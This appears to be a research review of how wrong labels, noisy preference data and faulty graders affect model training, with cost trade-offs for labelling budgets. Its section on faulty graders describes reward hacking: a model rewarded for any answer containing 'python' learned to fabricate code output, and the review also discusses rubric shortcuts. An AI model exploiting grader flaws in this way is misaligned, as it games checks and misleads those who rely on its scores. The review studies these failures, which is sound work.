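Newer experiments use labels that people got wrong. In CIFAR-10N, three online workers labelled each CIFAR-10 training image. One set of labels, which uses a single worker's answer for each image, is wrong for 17.2 percent of the images. Another set is deliberately worse. It uses a wrong answer wherever any of the three workers gave one, and is wrong for 40.2 percent.

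In *Find, Count and Fix Wrong Labels from a Trained Model*, Li, Fan and colleagues (2026) trained two image models on the version with wrong labels, used a program to remove suspicious images, and trained again. Accuracy on the test images rose by 11.6 percentage points for one model and 17.0 for the other. Removing the same number of images at random made little difference. The gains were this large partly because the researchers kept training well past the point of best test accuracy, until the models had memorised almost every wrong label. With earlier stopping, the wrong labels would have reduced accuracy less.

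Their program was also worse at detecting human errors than artificial ones. It flagged 54.8 percent of the images when 58.4 percent of the labels were wrong at random, but only 28.9 percent when people had mislabelled 39.4 percent. People tend to mislabel images that look like something else, so a model can fit these mistakes more easily than random ones.

An error rate of about 10 percent can do serious damage if the errors are consistent. In *Data Quality in RVL-CDIP*, Larson and Leach (2026) checked 400,000 scanned pages from lawsuits against tobacco companies, which researchers use to train programs to sort documents into 16 categories, and found that about 10.5 percent of the labels were wrong. Training on corrected labels made seven models that read only the page image 10.0 to 15.7 points more accurate on pages from other sources. The gain was at most 4.0 points on test pages from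 the same archive, so a developer who tested only on those pages would have missed most of the harm.

Training on corrected labels raised the accuracy of LayoutLMv3, a model that uses both the text and the image, from 83.7 to 97.2 percent on the outside pages. Nearly all of the improvement came from handwritten pages. The model recognised between 16 and 31 percent of them with the original labels, depending on the training run, and 93 percent with the corrected labels. The overall error rate did not show that the model had learned the wrong definition of a handwritten page from the original labels.

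Removing suspicious labels doesn't always help, however. In *Identifying Suspected Mislabeled Apps in Google Play Application Removal Prediction* (2026), none of the attempts to clean the training data improved a model that predicts which apps will disappear from Google's store. One group of apps suspected of being mislabeled made up about a third of the dataset and included the difficult cases from which the model learned to tell apps that disappear from apps that stay. The test labels contained the same kinds of errors as the training labels, so a better model could have scored worse.

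Correcting labels helps little when they are already good. *A Human-in-the-Loop Label Error Detection Framework Applied to Arabic-Script HTR Datasets* (2026) reports that correcting the cleanest handwriting datasets improved recognition by only 0.2 to 0.3 percentage points, a figure that includes the effect of correcting the test set.

### Noisy preferences and small fine-tuning sets

Chatbot comparisons seem to contain far more noise than image labels. *Optimal Transport for LLM Reward Modeling from Noisy Preference* (2026) estimates that between 1.4 and 47.8 percent of labels in public datasets are noisy. Its estimate for Anthropic's comparisons is 39 percent, close to the 37 percent of comparisons on which Anthropic's researchers disagreed with their own workers. Much of this noise may therefore be differences of opinion.

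Reward models tolerate random noise fairly well. In *Beyond Binary Preferences* (2026), a model trained on the original comparisons scored 0.843 on RewardBench, which tests whether a reward model rates the better answer higher. With half of the training labels replaced by random ones, it scored 0.757. Systematic errors that shifted the grades along the scale hardly mattered, with scores between 0.808 and 0.846. This is probably because an annotator who writes "slightly better" instead of "much better" still picks the right answer.

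The damage can grow when a developer uses the reward model to train a chatbot. In *Two Minds Better Than One* (2025), researchers reversed 30 percent of the comparisons used to train a reward model with 3 billion parameters. A chatbot trained with that reward model had a win rate of 48.7 percent, compared with 74.3 percent for one whose reward model learned from unaltered comparisons. The first chatbot's answers also got worse late in training, according to a separate judge. Training keeps pushing a chatbot towards answers that the reward model scores highly, including those it scores highly by mistake.

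Small fine-tuning sets, which adapt a finished model to a particular job, may tolerate even less error. *How Much of Your Data Can Suck?* (2025) reports that OpenAI's GPT-4o became much less accurate and less safe after fine-tuning on data that was only 10 percent incorrect. But the paper compared the result with GPT-4o before any fine-tuning, so fine-tuning itself may account for part of the drop. The researchers also chose the wrong examples deliberately, so a set of bad advice may have taught the model to give bad advice in general. A tired annotator's mistakes would be more varied.

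The choice of score can also hide the harm from wrong labels. *Sensitivity of Small Language Models to Fine-tuning Data Contamination* (2025) used METEOR, which measures how closely an answer's wording matches a reference. Google's Gemma 3 with 4 billion parameters scored 28.4 when a quarter of its training answers were counterfactual and 27.7 when all of them were. With irrelevant answers, the score fell from 33.5 to 10.8. A false answer can share most of its words with the true one, so the steady score doesn't show that the model's answers stayed correct.

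### Wrong answer keys and faulty graders

Developers train many reasoning models using reinforcement learning with verifiable rewards. The model attempts a problem several times, a program compares each attempt with an answer key or runs tests on it, and training makes the attempts that pass more likely. If an answer in the key is wrong, training can reward wrong attempts.

Researchers disagree about how much wrong labels harm training. Plesner, Guzmán and Athalye (2026), in *An Imperfect Verifier is Good Enough*, found only small losses in performance. Zhu and Kang (2026), in *Noisy Data is Destructive to Reinforcement Learning with Verifiable Rewards*, and Yang, Zhu and colleagues (2026), in *Can LLMs Learn to Reason Robustly under Noisy Supervision?*, found large ones. Egashira, Vero and colleagues (2026), in *Delay, Plateau, or Collapse*, found that the losses could be small or large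 depending on the kind of error.

| Study | Model and task | Errors | Result |
|---|---|---|---|
| Plesner and colleagues | Qwen3 8B, short Python programs | All verdicts on a problem reversed, 20% or 30% of the time | Loss of under 1 point at 20%, 2 points at 30% |
| Zhu and Kang | Qwen2.5-Math-7B, mathematics | 10% or 100% of answers replaced by the model's own mistakes | Loss of 1.5 or 9.8 points |
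| Zhu and Kang | Five larger models, database queries | Human errors in 62% of 600 items | Loss of 5.7 to 12.1 points |
| Yang and colleagues | Qwen3-4B-Base, 800 mathematics problems | 10%, 30% or 50% of answers replaced by ones the model would hardly ever give | Average scores of 44.5, 38.7 and 36.1 |
| Egashira and colleagues | OLMo3-7B and Qwen3-1.7B, decimal sums | Random errors at rates of 20% or 50% | Slower learning, similar final score |
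| Egashira and colleagues | The same | Any answer containing "python" approved | Collapse to almost zero |

Plesner and colleagues drew new random errors each time a problem came up, whereas an error in a real answer key is repeated every time. Reversing every verdict on a problem 20 percent of the time again leaves 0.6 of the signal, and because the model saw the same problems repeatedly, it was trained correctly on each one most of the time. Reversing verdicts on single attempts did more harm than reversing every verdict on a problem, lowering the best score from 0.900 to 0.864 at a rate of only 10 percent. Even the small losses are uncertain, since the confidence interval at 20 percent includes a loss of up to 2.9 points.

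Zhu and Kang used mistakes that the model itself had made, so it readily repeated them and was rewarded. They also found that at least 16 percent of the answers were correct in earlier work that had reported good results from wholly incorrect answers. Their database experiment is the closest to ordinary annotation, because people made the errors while building the dataset. That dataset also had an unusually high error rate, so the experiment can't show the effect of raising label accuracy from 95 to 99 percent.

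A wrong label that the model never gives as its answer can't mislead it in this way, because every attempt is marked wrong and the model learns nothing from the problem. Yang and colleagues still measured a drop of 5.8 points when the share of such labels rose from 10 to 30 percent, perhaps because a set of 800 problems is too small to lose many without hurting performance.

A model's earlier training also affects how well it tolerates wrong labels. Rahman, Shen and colleagues (2026), in *When Can LLMs Learn to Reason with Weak Supervision?*, found that Qwen models tolerated errors in the answer keys for mathematics and science, subjects they had seen a lot of before. Llama models trained on mathematics and Qwen models trained on unfamiliar graph puzzles got worse once half of the answers were wrong.

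Qwen models may seem to tolerate wrong labels partly because they have memorized benchmark problems. Gupta and Joshi (2026) review 58 studies of faulty graders in *Checking the Checkers*. In one, random rewards raised Qwen2.5-Math-7B's score on the MATH-500 benchmark by 21.4 points, compared with 29.1 for correct rewards. Given the first 60 percent of each problem's text, the same model could complete the text of 54.6 percent of the problems, while Llama 3.1 8B could do so for 3.8 percent. Of the 46 reviewed studies that trained a model, 44 used Qwen.

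The collapse in the last row of the table began with a very rare grading error. The grader approved any answer containing the word "python", and the model learned to write code and make up the code's output. Gupta and Joshi report that 0.6 percent of its answers were correct, compared with 85.6 percent with an error-free grader. When the grader instead approved any answer containing "Certainly", the model began its answers with that word but still calculated correctly, and its accuracy stopped improving at 64.3 percent. A spot check before training would have found few errors in either case.

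Gupta and Joshi conclude that whether a model can exploit an error matters more than how often the error occurs. This is a concern for anyone who buys rubrics. If a lawyer awards points for citing a statute without requiring the right one, a model can earn those points by citing any statute, a shortcut much like "python", even if every other criterion is perfect.

Wrongly approving an answer also tends to do more harm than wrongly rejecting one, although an accuracy rate counts both errors the same. In *Rate or Fate?* (2026), researchers trained Qwen2.5-3B on about 10,000 programming problems. The model solved 20.8 percent of the test problems after training with a faultless grader. Two faulty graders preserved equally little of the signal, but the model solved 16.0 percent with the grader that mostly rejected correct answers by mistake and 14.6 percent with the grader that mostly approved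 wrong ones.

### More labels per item or more items

A client with a fixed budget can buy three labels for each image or one label each for more images. In *Get Another Label?* (2008), Sheng, Provost and Ipeirotis found that repeated labels can be the better choice when annotators make many mistakes or when the items themselves cost money.

Suppose a client has $3,000, each label costs $0.10, and annotators are right 90 percent of the time. The client can have 30,000 images labelled once, or 10,000 images labelled three times and use the majority vote, which is right 97.2 percent of the time if the annotators' errors are independent. Both options can be converted into an equivalent number of perfectly labelled images with the simple estimate from the start, which multiplies the number of images by (1 − 2p)², where p is the share of labels that are wrong.

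| | One label per image | Three labels per image |
|---|---|---|
| Free images | 30,000, worth 19,200 | 10,000, worth 8,900 |
| Images at $2 each | 1,429, worth 914 | 1,304, worth 1,162 |

When images are free, a budget spent on one label per image is worth more than twice as much as the same budget spent on three. Single labels are still better when annotators are careless, because a vote of three can strengthen the signal by a factor of 1.5 at most. That is equivalent to having 2.25 times as many images, but the same money would label three times as many images once each. When each image costs $2, as a medical scan easily might, three labels per image are worth 27 percent more than one.

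Voting by real annotators removes fewer errors than this. In CIFAR-10N, combining the three answers for each picture leaves 9.0 percent of the labels wrong. If the workers' mistakes were independent, at most about 8 percent would be wrong, but the workers often mislabeled the same pictures.

Recent experiments mostly support labelling more items rather than collecting more labels per item. In *Training Dense Retrievers with Multiple Positive Passages* (2026), a search model ranked results better when a fixed number of labels covered more queries with one relevant passage each, rather than fewer queries with several. However, a language model made those labels, and the extra labels for a query marked additional passages instead of rechecking the same one. *Partial-Revelation Panel Forecasting* (2026) tested predictions of how a whole group of annotators would label an item. In all 15 comparisons,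 spreading the labels over many items worked better than concentrating them on a few. For recordings of emotional speech, a second label on the same item improved predictions less than half as much as the first.

According to Eckman, Gordon and Kreuter (2026), in *Human-Centered Data Collection for Machine Learning*, large projects typically buy about three labels for each of thousands of items. This looks expensive for training data with cheap images and a clear guideline. A client could instead send only the doubtful items to more people, much as Schmarje and colleagues suggest. *ACT as Human* (2025) tested a similar approach on labels from GPT-4o. People corrected the most suspicious labels, with a budget that covered a share of the dataset equal to the model's error rate plus 10 percentage points. In four of six datasets, models trained on the resulting labels did nearly as well as they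 would have with fully correct labels.

### Where near-perfect labels are worth the money

The case for near-perfect labels is strongest in test sets. A model can average out random errors in its training data, but a wrong test label always makes a correct answer count as wrong. *Correcting and Quantifying Systematic Errors in 3D Box Annotations for Autonomous Driving* (2026) measured how far the boxes around moving objects were misplaced in driving datasets, and added similar errors to the test labels of one dataset. A leading detector's score fell by more than the margin by which it had beaten the previous best. A small test set also makes it affordable to collect several careful opinions on each item.

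Labeling rare categories also justifies more spending. A developer who needs 2.8 times as many ordinary street scenes can send out a car with a camera, but may never find 2.8 times as many wheelchair users at night. In safety-critical work, the priority should be finding consistent mistakes. If annotators regularly miss children between parked cars, a car trained on their labels may learn to ignore those children, even if the dataset is 99 percent accurate.

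For common, harmless categories in a large training set, these experiments don't justify a uniform target of 99 percent. None of them compared training a model on labels that were 95 percent correct with training it on labels from the same annotators that were 99 percent correct. Other changes may improve a model as much at lower cost. Eckman and colleagues describe an experiment in which changing only the layout of the questions changed a model's accuracy at recognising offensive language and hate speech by two to three points.

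The experiments could still underestimate the effect of haste. Most added errors at random, and *Benchmarking Real-World Medical Image Classification with Noisy Labels* (2025) warns that even artificial errors that depend on the image may not resemble those of human experts. None used labels from people working against a deadline. An annotator with seven minutes for an image instead of sixteen will probably still find the pedestrian in the middle of the road but miss the small, dark figures at its edge. The errors would then be concentrated in the scenes that are hardest for the model, where a large number of easy images can't correct them.
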